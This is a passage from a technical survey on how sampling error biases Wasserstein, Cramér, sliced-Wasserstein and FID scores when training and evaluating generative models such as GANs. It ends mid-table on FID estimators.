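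In a larger experiment, a network learned to predict a song's year, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 numerical features. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units, made 40 passes through the data, and assigned a probability to each of the 90 years. Each song has different features and only one correct year, so in effect k = 1. Training on the Cramér distance, described below, gave the lowest root mean squared error, 8.89 years. Training on sample W1 did significantly worse.

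The song experiment is weaker evidence for the wrong-minimum problem than it looks. Cramér training also reached a lower sample W1 loss on the test songs than W1 training. A wrong minimum cannot easily explain this, because sample W1 is the loss that W1 training is meant to reduce. Slow optimisation, which Bellemare and colleagues also report, is a likelier cause.

### Points that are placed too well

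A generator can also lower its score by producing points that are more evenly spread than random draws. Bencheikh and Jourdain (2021), in *Approximation rate in Wasserstein distance of probability measures on the real line*, study how close n equally weighted points can come to P. In W1, one best choice is the set of quantiles at levels 1/(2n), 3/(2n), …, (2n − 1)/(2n). Its distance from P is exactly

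(1/n) × ∫ (distance from nF(x) to the nearest whole number) dx.

The integrand is at most 1/2, so for data in an interval of length L the error is at most L/(2n). If the density is positive throughout the interval, the error is close to L/(4n) for large n. Random samples have an error of order 1/√n. For 100 points and a standard normal P, the placed points are about 0.016 from P, and random ones are about 0.13 from P.

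Heavy tails reduce the advantage of placed points over random samples. For a power law with tail exponent β, placed points have an error of order n^(−(1−1/β)), which follows from results of Bencheikh and Jourdain. At β = 3 this is n^(−2/3), still faster than the n^(−1/2) of random samples. For β between 1 and 2 the two rates are the same, because most of the error comes from the far tail, which n points of equal weight cannot represent well wherever they are placed.

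Seeger (2026), in *Error Estimates for Deterministic Empirical Approximations of Probability Measures*, illustrates the difference with yes/no data. If the probability of yes is 0.6, a program that outputs exactly 12 yes and 8 no in every batch of 20 has zero error, while a batch of 20 independent draws has an error of 0.086 on average. When the probability times the batch size n is not a whole number, rounding leaves the program with an error of order 1/n. For bounded data in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the rates that Seeger collects have the same exponent for placed and random points, with both errors of order n^(−1/d).

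On the real line, a generator that doesn't draw independent samples can score much better than one that does. Suppose the real data are 1,000 points from a standard normal distribution. A generator that draws 1,000 independent points from the same distribution scores 0.058 on average. A program that returns the same 1,000 quantiles of that distribution every time scores about 0.041, which is 30 per cent lower, but it would be useless to anyone who needs independent random values. An evaluator who can compute the quantiles of Q may use them to remove the generator's sampling noise, but should then do so for every generator in the comparison.

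### Copying the training data

A generator that stores the real sample and replays it has Q = P_n. If the evaluator scores generators on the data they were trained on, this one gets W1(P_n, Q) = 0, the lowest possible score. For 1,000 standard normal observations, the true distribution would score 0.041 on average.

Fresh test data removes this advantage over the true distribution, but copying still scores well. If a generator replays 50,000 training values and is tested against 1,000 new ones, its average score is only about 1 per cent higher (worse) than that of the true distribution. A generator that has learned the right shape but is shifted by 0.05 scores about 0.060. Ranking the copier ahead of the shifted generator is correct in terms of W1, because the distribution of 50,000 stored values is on average only 0.006 from P. But W1 does not measure novelty, so the copier is not penalised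 for producing nothing new.

*Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) proposes that a useful model should at least be closer to the true distribution P than its training set is. It also explains why many scores cannot check this. A batch of m draws from a list of m² stored outputs of a good model will quite likely contain no repeats, and then it looks just like m draws from the model itself. So if a score is accurate with only m generated points, the model and the list must have nearly the same true distance from P. For a list the size of a 50,000-point training set, m is about 224.

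The problem occurs in practice with images. A memorised training set got a better Fréchet Inception Distance on test data than a GAN did (5.63 against 38.6). *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) analysed a large public competition and found that memorisation correlated strongly with good results on the most popular image scores.

### The Cramér distance

Squaring the differences instead of taking absolute values makes the mean the best choice at every threshold. The Cramér distance is

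C(P, Q) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

To see that it is k-proper, write F_k − G as (F_k − F) + (F − G). The first part has mean zero and variance F(1 − F)/k, and the second is fixed. When the sum is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes. Integrating over x gives

mean of C(P_k, Q) = C(P, Q) + (1/k) ∫ F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx.

The last term is finite whenever P has a finite mean, and it does not depend on Q. The average score is therefore lowest when C(P, Q) is zero, which happens only for Q = P. For every k, the difference between two generators' average scores equals the difference between their true Cramér distances.

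The correct generator now has the better (lower) average Cramér score in both earlier examples. Against one uniform observation, the true distribution averages 1/6 and the point mass at 1/2 averages 1/4. Against ten observations with a rare outcome, the correct generator averages 0.00475 and the one that omits the outcome averages 0.00725.

For a single observation, the Cramér distance is the continuous ranked probability score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove more generally that a distance is k-proper if it equals the expected score of Q minus the expected score of P under a proper scoring rule. The KL divergence is another such distance.

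Since the average sample loss differs from the true loss only by a constant, the gradients are unbiased too. Bellemare and colleagues show that among the integrals of |F − G|^p, only p = 2 has this property. But Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues prove in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) that the gradients for both W1 and the Cramér type of distance are unbiased when the critic network is fixed and biased when it is learned from the same kind of samples. Changing the distance therefore does not by itself remove gradient bias from GAN training.

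### Finite generated samples and the energy distance

The proof assumes that the evaluator knows Q exactly. If the evaluator has only m generated points, the average score includes an extra term, (1/m) ∫ G(1 − G) dx, which is smaller for generators with less spread. In the rare-outcome example with m = 10, the correct generator's average rises to 0.0095, while the generator that omits the outcome stays at 0.00725. The wrong generator therefore scores better again, and the correct one needs at least 20 generated points to beat it.

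Another formula for the same distance provides a remedy. If X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q, then

C(P, Q) = mean of |X − Y| − ½ × mean of |X − X′| − ½ × mean of |Y − Y′|.

Twice this quantity is the energy distance, which also works in higher dimensions. If an evaluator estimates each mean by averaging over pairs of points, never pairing a point with itself, the result is an unbiased estimate of C(P, Q) for any n and m of at least two. Individual estimates can be negative.

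### What the Cramér distance gives up

As the argument about rare outcomes requires, the Cramér distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Its square root does, so the problem returns if an evaluator takes square roots before averaging. For two outcomes one unit apart, the square root equals the difference in probability, which is also W1. The average scores in the rare-outcome example are therefore 0.050 and 0.060 again.

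The Cramér distance also no longer measures how far mass has to travel. Moving a share s of the mass from one point to another a distance D away gives a W1 distance of sD but a Cramér distance of s²D. Moving 1 per cent of the mass by 100 units and moving all of it by one unit both give a W1 distance of 1, but their Cramér distances are 0.01 and 1. Rare, extreme errors can therefore dominate W1 but hardly affect the Cramér distance.

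*Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) derives closed formulas for normal distributions and shows that the Cramér distance also gives differences in spread less weight, relative to shifts, than W1 does. By these formulas, doubling the standard deviation of a standard normal distribution counts as much as shifting it by 0.80 under W1, but only as much as shifting it by 0.57 under the Cramér distance.

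A proper score is still subject to sampling noise. When the true standard normal distribution and a copy shifted by 0.05 are scored on the same 1,000 observations, the shifted copy gets the better Cramér score in about 22 per cent of samples. Even the best method, which picks the distribution whose mean is nearer to the sample mean, is wrong 21 per cent of the time.

### How much the failure matters

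Thorarinsdottir and colleagues acknowledge that W1 is asymptotically proper. As k grows, the average score of the true distribution tends to zero and that of any fixed Q tends to W1(P, Q), so every fixed wrong generator eventually scores worse than the true distribution. Bellemare and colleagues have a similar result for gradients. If F and G agree only at isolated points, the sample gradient converges to the true one under mild conditions.

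The distortion also shrinks faster than the sampling error. The median of a binomial count is within one of its mean, so the best-scoring distribution function is within 1/k of F at every x. For data in [0, 1] and k = 1,000, the best-scoring generator is therefore at most 0.001 from the truth in W1, while the sampling error can be ten times as large. An evaluator with one large sample can ignore the distortion.

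Jang and colleagues consider two nerve cells that fire at random, each at a constant rate. They prove that if the harmonic mean of the two rates is fixed, the expected W1 distance between the first N firing times of one cell and those of the other is smallest when the rates are equal.

That condition does not match the evaluator's problem, in which the real rate is fixed and only the generator's can vary. If we take one event from each cell, with a mean wait of 1 second for the real cell and b seconds for the simulated one, the formula of Jang and colleagues gives an expected distance of (1 + b²)/(1 + b). This is 1 at the correct value, b = 1, but falls to its minimum of 0.83 at b = 0.41. A simulated cell that fires more than twice as fast as the real one therefore gets a better average score than a perfect simulation. Holding the harmonic mean fixed rules this out, because shortening one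 cell's mean wait then lengthens the other's.

The advantage of underspread models depends on the number of observations behind each separate score, not on the total. The song data set has one year per song. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compared 15 climate models over 154 areas of Europe, with 30 annual temperature maxima in each area. Averaging scores over many songs or areas reduces random noise but not this advantage, which makes the advantage more likely to decide the ranking. Because it is often hard to tell whether k is large enough, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues advise ranking models by a k-proper distance. They add that the objection may not apply to hypothesis tests. For example, a permutation test based on W1 keeps its guaranteed false-alarm rate at any sample size.

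## How has sampling error misled the training and evaluation of GANs?

From 2017 to about 2021, many researchers treated the loss of a Wasserstein GAN as an estimate of W1 between real and generated images, and so as a measure of quality. Tests against exact optimal transport calculations then showed that the loss could be far from W1. Surprisingly, they also showed that critics that estimated the exact distance between batches more accurately trained worse generators.

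Diffusion models, which turn noise into images step by step and need no critic, have since replaced GANs in most image generation. The GAN results are therefore partly of historical interest, but the sampling error they revealed affects W1 scores for any kind of generator.

### How the loss became a measure of quality

The loss of a Wasserstein GAN is the difference between the critic's average scores on a real batch and a generated one. It would equal W1(P, Q) if the critic were the best function in the dual form and the averages were taken over the full distributions. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed using the loss to track training, and people took a falling loss as a sign of better images. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, list several later works that relied on this interpretation,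 including one of their own.

Three errors separate the loss from W1(P, Q). The data set has only n real items, so even an exact calculation would give the distance from P_n instead of P. Training also uses small batches, often of 64 items, and a critic that adapts to chance differences within a batch pushes the loss up towards the distance between two batches. Finally, the critic may not reach the best function, which makes the loss too low if the critic's slope stays within the limit. Errors of opposite sign can partly cancel, so a plausible loss is not evidence that any of them is small.

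A data set of 50,000 points drawn from a standard normal distribution on the real line is on average 0.006 from that distribution in Wasserstein-1 distance. Two batches of 64 points, one from the data and one from the generator, are on average 0.23 apart even if the generator is perfect, and shifting the generator by 0.08 would raise this average only to 0.24. The distance between batches is therefore a poor measure of the generator's error late in training.

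A critic trains on thousands of batches, so it could in principle avoid the batch error by learning the differences that persist across them. Stanczuk and colleagues distinguish two quantities that the loss might estimate. The first is the difference between the averages of the best function for P and Q on a fresh pair of batches. This is correct on average and has an error of order 1/√n in any dimension, but nobody knows the function in advance. The second is the exact W1 distance between the two batches, which has the upward bias described earlier.

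### Three comparisons with exact transport

A linear program can compute W1 exactly between two finite sets of images. The experiments below measure the distance between two images by the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. Most of the critics in these experiments use a gradient penalty, which replaced weight clipping in many Wasserstein GANs. The penalty increases the critic's training loss whenever its slope differs from one at points between real and generated images.

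Pinetz, Soukup and Pock (2019), in *On the estimation of the Wasserstein distance in generative models*, trained the critic on two sets of 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, using every image at every step. This removes both kinds of sampling error and tests only whether the critic finds the best function. With the gradient penalty, the critic's estimate of the distance had not converged after 30,000 steps, and it depended on the learning rate and the weight of the penalty.

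Stanczuk and colleagues tested a critic under conditions closer to real training. They fixed two sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained the critic on batches of 64 for 300,000 updates, whereas in an actual GAN it typically gets at most ten updates before the generator changes. The exact distance between the two sets was 41.21. The critic's estimate, divided by the steepest slope they found in the critic, was about a tenth of that. The true steepest slope may be higher, which would make the estimate lower. Varying the penalty, batch size, learning rate and network design did not close the gap.

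Both sets in this experiment contain real photographs. If they are random draws from the same collection, the distance between their sources is zero, and 41.21 is itself a baseline distance. In that case, the critic failed to find the best function for these two sets, but its lower value was a better estimate of the distance between the sources.

In a second test, Stanczuk and colleagues trained a GAN on a mixture of eight normal distributions in the plane. At the end of training, the exact distance between samples of 1,000 points was 6.92 times the critic's rescaled loss. They treat the sampling error in this distance as negligible in two dimensions. But the true distance is smallest at the end of training, so the upward bias from sampling matters most then, and some of the gap may come from the samples rather than the critic.

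Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, asked how well critics estimate the distance between batches. They compared weight clipping and the gradient penalty with a method called the c-transform, which drops the limit on slope. Let φ be any function that the critic computes. For each generated item y, the method sets

ψ(y) = the minimum of |x − y| − φ(x) over all real items x in the batch.

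If ψ is the c-transform of φ over the batch, then φ(x) + ψ(y) is at most |x − y| for every pair in the batch. The average of φ over the real items plus the average of ψ over the generated ones therefore cannot exceed the cost of any transport plan. For any φ, this sum is a lower bound on W1 between the two batches, and training raises it. Mallasto and colleagues found this method more accurate than the standard ones. They also tried a smoothed version of the c-transform.

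The three studies test different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Critic's training data | Exact distance for comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinetz and colleagues | Two fixed sets of 500 images, all at every step | Between the two sets | No convergence after 30,000 steps |
| Stanczuk and colleagues | Batches of 64 from two fixed sets of 10,000 | Between the full sets | Estimate about ten times too low |
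| Mallasto and colleagues | A new pair of batches at every step | Between new pairs of batches | c-transform more accurate |

Only the last comparison concerns batches, so the c-transform's good result there does not contradict the bad results for the gradient penalty. That result also does not show that the c-transform estimates W1(P, Q) well, because in high dimensions the distance between batches is itself far from W1(P, Q).

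### What dimension does to the error

Weed and Bach credit Dudley with the basic result. If a distribution on d-dimensional space has a density, the mean of W1(P_n, P) is at least of order n^(−1/d). For bounded data and d of 3 or more, it is also at most of this order. Halving the mean distance then takes 2^d times as much data.

| Dimension d | Factor of extra data that halves the error | Points needed, starting from 1,000 |
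|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |

The first row follows the standard rate for the line. In the other rows, placing the points well instead of drawing them at random would not improve the exponent.

Photographs have thousands of pixel values but do not fill the space of all possible values. Weed and Bach prove that the rate at which samples converge in Wasserstein distance depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the dimension of the set that holds nearly all its mass. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, applies this result to generative models and notes that convergence can be substantially faster than the number of pixels would suggest.

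He also bounds the error of the generated sample separately. Suppose a generator turns noise into outputs and has slope at most L. Any plan that moves a noise sample onto the noise distribution then gives a plan for the outputs that costs at most L times as much. So

W1(Q_m, Q) ≤ L × the W1 distance between the m noise points and the noise distribution.

The rate for the generated sample is therefore no worse than the rate for the noise, however many pixels the outputs have. This helps only if the noise has few dimensions, but GAN noise often has 100 or more, according to Stanczuk and colleagues.

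The measured distance between sets of images is still unreliable when their intrinsic dimension is taken into account. Stanczuk and colleagues cite estimates of around 20 for the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 and of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They drew pairs of samples from a standard normal distribution in 20 dimensions, where the true distance is zero, and the measured distance was still far from zero with 10,000 points in each sample. By extrapolation, they estimate that reaching an average distance of 0.1 would take more than 10^20 points, and reaching 0.01 more than 10^40. On the real line, two samples of 10,000 standard normal points are 0.018 apart on average. Pinetz and colleagues describe the distance between CIFAR batches as changing at a square-root rate, but the rate is far slower for data of intrinsic dimension 20.

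*From Approximation to Emergence* retells an example of this difficulty from Arora, Ge and colleagues' 2017 work on GANs. Each point has d coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. The squared distance between two such points is a sum of d independent terms with mean 2/d each, so for large d it is nearly always close to 2. Almost every pair of points is then about √2 apart, and no way of pairing two batches makes the average distance much smaller. The W1 distance between the batches is close to √2 although both come from the same distribution, and it stays far from zero for any sample size that is polynomial in d.

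### Why a better estimate gave worse images

Mallasto and colleagues found that the c-transform, their most accurate method for estimating the Wasserstein distance, did not produce the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA with a stronger network and computed the exact distance between the real and generated batches after each generator update. The c-transform tracked this distance very closely, but the faces were blurred. With the gradient penalty, the loss was far from the exact distance and did not fall during training, yet the faces kept improving and looked realistic.

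The high-dimensional normal example suggests a reason. Suppose a generator multiplies every output's distance from the centre by a, so that a = 1 is a perfect generator and a = 0 always returns the mean. Real points lie about 1 from the centre, so the true W1 distance is about 1 − a. The squared distance between a real point and a generated one is close to 1 + a², so the distance between batches is about √(1 + a²).

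| Shrinking factor a | True distance | Approximate distance between batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 0 (always the mean) | 1 | 1.00 |

As one column rises, the other falls. A generator trained to minimise the batch distance would end up producing the same output every time. This is the same preference for too little spread described in the previous section, but on the line it is weak except for very small samples. There, with standard normal data and batches of 64, the batch distance averages 0.23 for the perfect generator and 0.80 for the constant one.

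The same example also makes the accuracy of the c-transform less impressive. If φ is zero everywhere, ψ(y) is the distance from y to the nearest real item in the batch. In the example, this is almost the full batch distance because all distances are nearly equal. A critic can therefore estimate the batch distance well in high dimensions even if it has learned very little about the data.

Stanczuk and colleagues confirmed the reversal in simulations. For standard normal data in more than about 15 dimensions, a batch of real points was on average closer to copies of the mean than to another real batch. On CelebA, a batch that repeated the average face had a mean distance of 47.91 from real batches. A batch of cluster centres was closer, at 39.44, and a batch of real faces was farther away than either. Pinetz and colleagues had found something similar on CIFAR, where blurred outputs scored about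 16, lower than the score of a second batch of real images.

The cluster centres come from geometric k-medians, which chooses k points to minimise the total distance from each data item to its nearest point. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that, among distributions on at most k points, one on these centres is closest to the data set in W1. They weight each centre by its cluster's share of the data and measure the distance to the whole data set, whereas GAN training uses random batches of equally weighted items. The theorem therefore suggests that blurred averages are a likely outcome of training, but it does not prove that training must produce them. The pictures generated by the c-transform GAN support this, because they look much like the cluster centres.

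Sampling error may not fully explain why the generated faces were blurred. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained with the Sinkhorn divergence, which adds a penalty of weight ε to the transport cost for plans that are far from pairing items at random, and subtracts a correction so that identical batches have divergence zero. The divergence is close to W1 when ε is small and much less sensitive to dimension when ε is large. With ε = 100, two samples of 500 points from the 20-dimensional normal distribution had a divergence close to zero. Yet the faces stayed blurred for ε from 0.01 to 100, even with the divergence between batches computed directly instead of learned by a critic.

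The remaining preference for low spread should be slight when ε is very large. In the normal example with batches of 64, a calculation like the one above shows that the best-scoring generator has a ≈ 0.97. Stanczuk and colleagues therefore blame the pixel distance as well. They show pairs of unrelated photographs that are closer in pixel values than a photograph and a slightly altered copy of it. With such a distance, even the exact W1 between the full distributions may rank images differently than a person would. Their experiments do not show how much of the blur comes from each cause.

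### Why Wasserstein GANs worked anyway

If the loss estimated W1 so poorly, something else must explain why Wasserstein GANs succeeded. One possible explanation is that limiting the critic's slope makes training more stable whatever the loss. Stanczuk and colleagues found that the limit also improved an original GAN on a small test problem, although its loss has no theoretical connection with slopes. They also cite a 2017 comparison of many GAN losses on four data sets, which tried 100 random settings for each loss. With well-chosen settings, the original GAN performed nearly as well as the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty. The Wasserstein version's early advantage may therefore have come partly from lucky settings.

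A second line of work stopped treating W1 as the quantity that critics estimate. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, Arora and colleagues proposed measuring distance using only the critics that a given network can represent. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate then grows roughly in proportion to the number of critic parameters, rather than exponentially with the dimension of the data. *Some Theoretical Insights into Wasserstein GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and Tanielian, 2021) proves a matching rate for one type of critic with slope at most one. For bounded data, this restricted distance between P_n and P is, with high probability, at most of order 1/√n, whatever the dimension of the data.

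The constant in this bound grows with the number of parameters Q at least as fast as Q^(3/2). A small critic with 500 parameters already gives Q^(3/2) ≈ 11,000, so the bound gives a useful convergence rate but not a useful estimate of the error at realistic sample sizes. A restricted distance can also be small because the critic is too weak to detect a difference. A larger critic detects more real differences, but also more chance differences between samples.

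This is still the accepted view. *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) treats clipping and gradient penalties as useful heuristics and warns that a restricted distance can generalise well from samples but still miss features of the data.

### Tests on low-dimensional data

In one or two dimensions, an evaluator can compute W1 between large samples directly, without the critic. Sampling error still biases the scores, but never by more than the baseline distance. So if two generators' average scores differ by more than the baseline, the one with the lower average is closer to P. A smaller difference doesn't settle which is closer.

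Biau and colleagues trained GANs on mixtures of one, four or nine normal distributions in the plane, with generators and critics of four different depths. They scored each GAN by the W1 distance between samples of 4,096 points, averaged over 20 draws, and took the worst score from five training runs. Deeper critics gave lower W1 scores, but deeper generators tended to give higher scores when the critic's depth was fixed. The pattern was similar whether the GAN trained on unlimited data or on 5,000 points.

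The theory for the line gives only a lower limit on the baseline in the plane. Projecting points onto one axis never increases the distance between them, so W1 in the plane is at least W1 for either coordinate. For two samples of 4,096 points from a single normal distribution, the baseline is therefore at least 0.028 standard deviations. Averaging over 20 draws makes the score less variable but does not lower this baseline.

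Large failures easily exceed this baseline. Suppose nine narrow clusters of equal weight sit on a square grid, and a generator misses one. A ninth of the mass must move at least about one grid spacing, so the true distance is at least about 0.11 spacings, whereas the lower limit on the baseline is about 0.017. The W1 differences due to lost clusters are therefore likely to be real. The share of the true distribution that the generated points covered also rose with the depth of the critic, which supports this reading. Small differences between neighbouring depths are less certain, and ranking those depths would require a baseline measured in the plane with the same sample sizes.

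The particle-jet tests of Kansal and colleagues, described earlier, are closer to the theory for the real line because they score one feature at a time and include a baseline. For jet mass, the scores for the smeared sample and the sample with a missing tail differed by more than five times the baseline, so the smeared sample is very probably farther from the real data. But these samples were deliberately distorted, and two good generators could easily differ by less than the baseline. A close match on jet mass also doesn't test the other features or the relations between them.

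## Do one-dimensional projections or Fréchet scores avoid the problem?

People who evaluate generative models on high-dimensional data rarely compute W1 between the full samples, because with n samples in d dimensions its error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). One alternative is to project the data onto lines and average the one-dimensional distances. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is far more common, compares only the means and covariances of image features. For both alternatives, the error shrinks as a power of n that doesn't depend on the dimension, but the usual estimates are still too high on average when the generator is good.

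### Slicing as an algorithm

The sliced Wasserstein distance between n real and n generated points in d dimensions takes four steps.

1. Draw a random direction, for instance by dividing d independent standard normal numbers by the length of the vector they form.
2. Project every point onto the line in that direction, which turns each point into a single number.
3. Sort the two lists of numbers, pair them in order and average the gaps. This gives the W1 distance along the line.
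4. Repeat for M directions and average the M distances.

As M grows, the result approaches the average over all directions. Suppose the real points are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the generated points are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Along either axis, both samples project to 0 and 1, so the distance is zero. Along the diagonal through (1, 1), the real points project to 0 and 1.41 and both generated points project to 0.71, so the distance is 0.71. The average over all directions is 0.37, while the ordinary W1 distance in the plane is 1.

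The sliced distance never exceeds the ordinary one, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Wang (2026), in *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures*, also proves that in any finite dimension one distance tends to zero exactly when the other does. The two distances can shrink at very different speeds.

### Why the rate for the line carries over

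If n points are independent draws from P, their projections onto a fixed line are independent draws from the projected distribution. The bound for the line therefore applies to each direction θ, and averaging over directions gives

mean sliced W1 between P_n and P ≤ (average of J1(θ) over all directions) / √n,

where J1(θ) is the value of J1 for the projected data. A projected value is never larger than the length of the vector X, so every J1(θ) is at most twice the integral of √P(‖X‖ > t) over t from 0 to infinity. *Central limit theorem for the Sliced 1-Wasserstein distance* (2022) assumes that this integral is finite and derives a limit law like the one on the line. Slightly more than two finite moments of ‖X‖ are enough.

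If the data are standard normal in d dimensions, every one-dimensional projection is standard normal too, so the baseline distance does not depend on d. Slicing also removes the worst ranking failure of the previous section. With batches of 64, a generator that always returns the mean now scores worse than a perfect one in every dimension.

For orders above 1, gaps and thin regions can slow the convergence of sliced distances, as they do on the line. *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019) obtains the standard rate for order r if a sliced version of J_r is finite, and otherwise a rate no worse than n^(−1/(2r)) under a moment condition. According to *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022), the estimated distance between two different distributions on a bounded set converges at the standard rate for every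 order. The slow rates therefore matter mainly when the generator's distribution is close to the data distribution.

### Small values and the choice of directions

A convergence rate that does not depend on the dimension is less helpful if the distance itself shrinks as the dimension d grows. Suppose the data are standard normal and a generator reproduces them correctly except that it shifts the first coordinate by one. The ordinary W1 distance is 1 in every dimension. After projection onto a random line, the distance equals the absolute value of the first component of the line's unit direction vector, which averages about 0.80/√d.

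| Dimension d | Sliced W1 for a unit shift in one coordinate | Baseline, 10,000 points per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

The sample size has to grow in proportion to d to keep the true distance at a fixed multiple of the baseline. If every coordinate is shifted by one, the average projected shift is about 0.80 in any dimension, so the sample size doesn't have to grow with d.

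The choice of directions adds a second sampling error. In the example of the single shifted coordinate, the distances along different directions have a standard deviation of about three quarters of their mean. The average over 100 directions is therefore off by about 8 per cent, whether the data have 100 or 1,000 dimensions. Bischoff and colleagues tested this kind of shift in 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions and found that 100 directions were enough in all three cases.

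Averaging over more directions does not reduce the bias from the finite sample, because every slice has the same upward bias as any W1 score on the line.

The "max-sliced" distance instead uses the direction in which the distance is largest. It is 1 for the single shifted coordinate, but it also picks up chance differences. In the direction of the error in a sample's mean, W1 is at least the length of that error, which is about √(d/n) for standard normal data. With 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, even a perfect generator's sample is at a max-sliced distance of about 1 or more from the truth. *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2024) proves essentially matching upper and lower bounds that do not depend on the dimension for data in a ball of fixed radius. The example does not contradict this, because the typical length of a standard normal vector is √d, which grows with the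 dimension.

### Experiments with sample size and dimension

Bischoff and colleagues compared the sliced W2 distance with two alternatives. One trains a classifier to tell two samples apart. The other, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between them. In each test, they compared the distance between a true sample and a wrong one with the distance between two true samples.

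The first test used a two-dimensional mixture of normals and a single normal with the same mean and covariance. At 50 points per sample, none of the three methods reflected the difference. By 1,000 points the values had stabilised and separated the two cases. In ten dimensions, 8 points were enough to detect the shift when every coordinate was shifted by one. When only one coordinate was shifted, all three methods did poorly on samples of up to 80 points.

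They then fixed the sample size at 10,000, shifted one coordinate by 1 and raised the dimension from 5 to 1,000. In high dimensions, only the classifier still separated the shifted samples from the true ones. We would expect the sliced distance to fail here, given the table above.

On features of ImageNet photographs, the sliced distance and the classifier separated a diffusion model's images from real ones even with small samples. FID did so only with more than 2,000 images, in large part because it relies on a fitted covariance.

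### FID and its bias

FID passes each image through a network trained to recognise objects, usually Inception-v3, which turns it into 2,048 numbers called features. It then fits one normal distribution to the real features and another to the generated ones, and reports the squared W2 distance between the two normals. FID is named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the name to a 1957 paper in which Fréchet studied a distance between probability distributions that Paul Lévy had proposed.

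For normals with means μ and ν and covariance matrices A and B, the formula is

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A + B − 2(A^(1/2) B A^(1/2))^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

The usual estimate plugs in the sample mean and covariance. For 2,048 features, the covariance has about 2.1 million distinct entries, each estimated with some error. Even if the generator is perfect, these errors make the two normals differ, and because the distance cannot be negative, the estimate is above zero on average. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands the distance in powers of the covariance error. If the reference is known exactly and the features are independent standard normals, the second-order term gives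 a bias of about d(d + 1)/(4n), plus a much smaller term from the mean. For d = 2,048 and n = 50,000, this is 21. Real Inception features vary much less, so the bias on real images is smaller.

The bias also depends on the generator. If its features have standard deviation b instead of 1, the true FID is d(1 − b)² and the bias becomes b × d(d + 1)/(4n), which is smaller for a generator with too little spread. A generator with b < 1 therefore gets a better average score than the correct one whenever 1 − b is below (d + 1)/(4n). With 50,000 images, this happens when the spread is up to 1 per cent too small, and with 10,000, up to 5 per cent.

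Chong and Forsyth (2019) drew attention to this dependence on the model in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. They point out that scoring every model on the same number of images does not remove it, and they call all comparisons by the usual FID unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite an example by Bińkowski and colleagues with exactly normal features, in which FID estimates from 50,000 samples consistently gave the wrong order.

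Chen and colleagues measured the error of the usual estimate for seven ImageNet generators of several kinds. With 50,000 images per generator, the error averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across generators. At that sample size, the bias probably reverses the ranking of models like these only when their scores are nearly tied. It is still a serious error in the score itself, and it makes scores from different sample sizes incomparable.

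### Extrapolating to infinite samples

The leading part of the bias is a/n, where a is unknown but does not depend on n. Chong and Forsyth compute FID at several sample sizes, plot it against 1/n, fit a straight line and take the line's value at 1/n = 0, which they call FID∞. To make the finite-sample scores more accurate, they also use quasi-Monte Carlo integration, which spreads the generator's random inputs more evenly than independent draws do.

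The simplest version, from Chen and colleagues, splits N images into groups of N/3 and 2N/3, doubles the larger group's score and subtracts the smaller group's. If the bias with n images is a/n, the two bias terms are 2 × 3a/(2N) and 3a/N, which cancel. In their ImageNet tests, the usual estimate was off by an average of 3.59 with 10,000 images and 1.72 with 20,000. Nearly all of this error is upward bias, so the method would leave an error of about 2 × 1.72 − 3.59, or −0.15.

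The remaining bias comes from terms of order 1/n² and higher, which can be large when there are many features. In a simulation with 5,000 features, 100,000 samples and a true FID of 5, the usual estimate averaged 37.9 and FID∞ averaged −9.1, even though a squared distance cannot be negative.

### Sample-optimal estimation

Chen and colleagues ask how many samples any method needs to estimate FID, assuming normal features, an exactly known reference and a bounded scale. If the number of samples n is below d/(128ε²), no estimator can guarantee a probability of at least two thirds of coming within ε of the true FID. The achievable errors, up to constant factors, are as follows.

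| Estimator | Error from n samples | Samples for a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| Usual plug-in | √(d/n) + d²/n | d² |
| FID∞ | √(d/n) + d³/n² | d^(3/2) |
| Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD) | √(d/n) | d |

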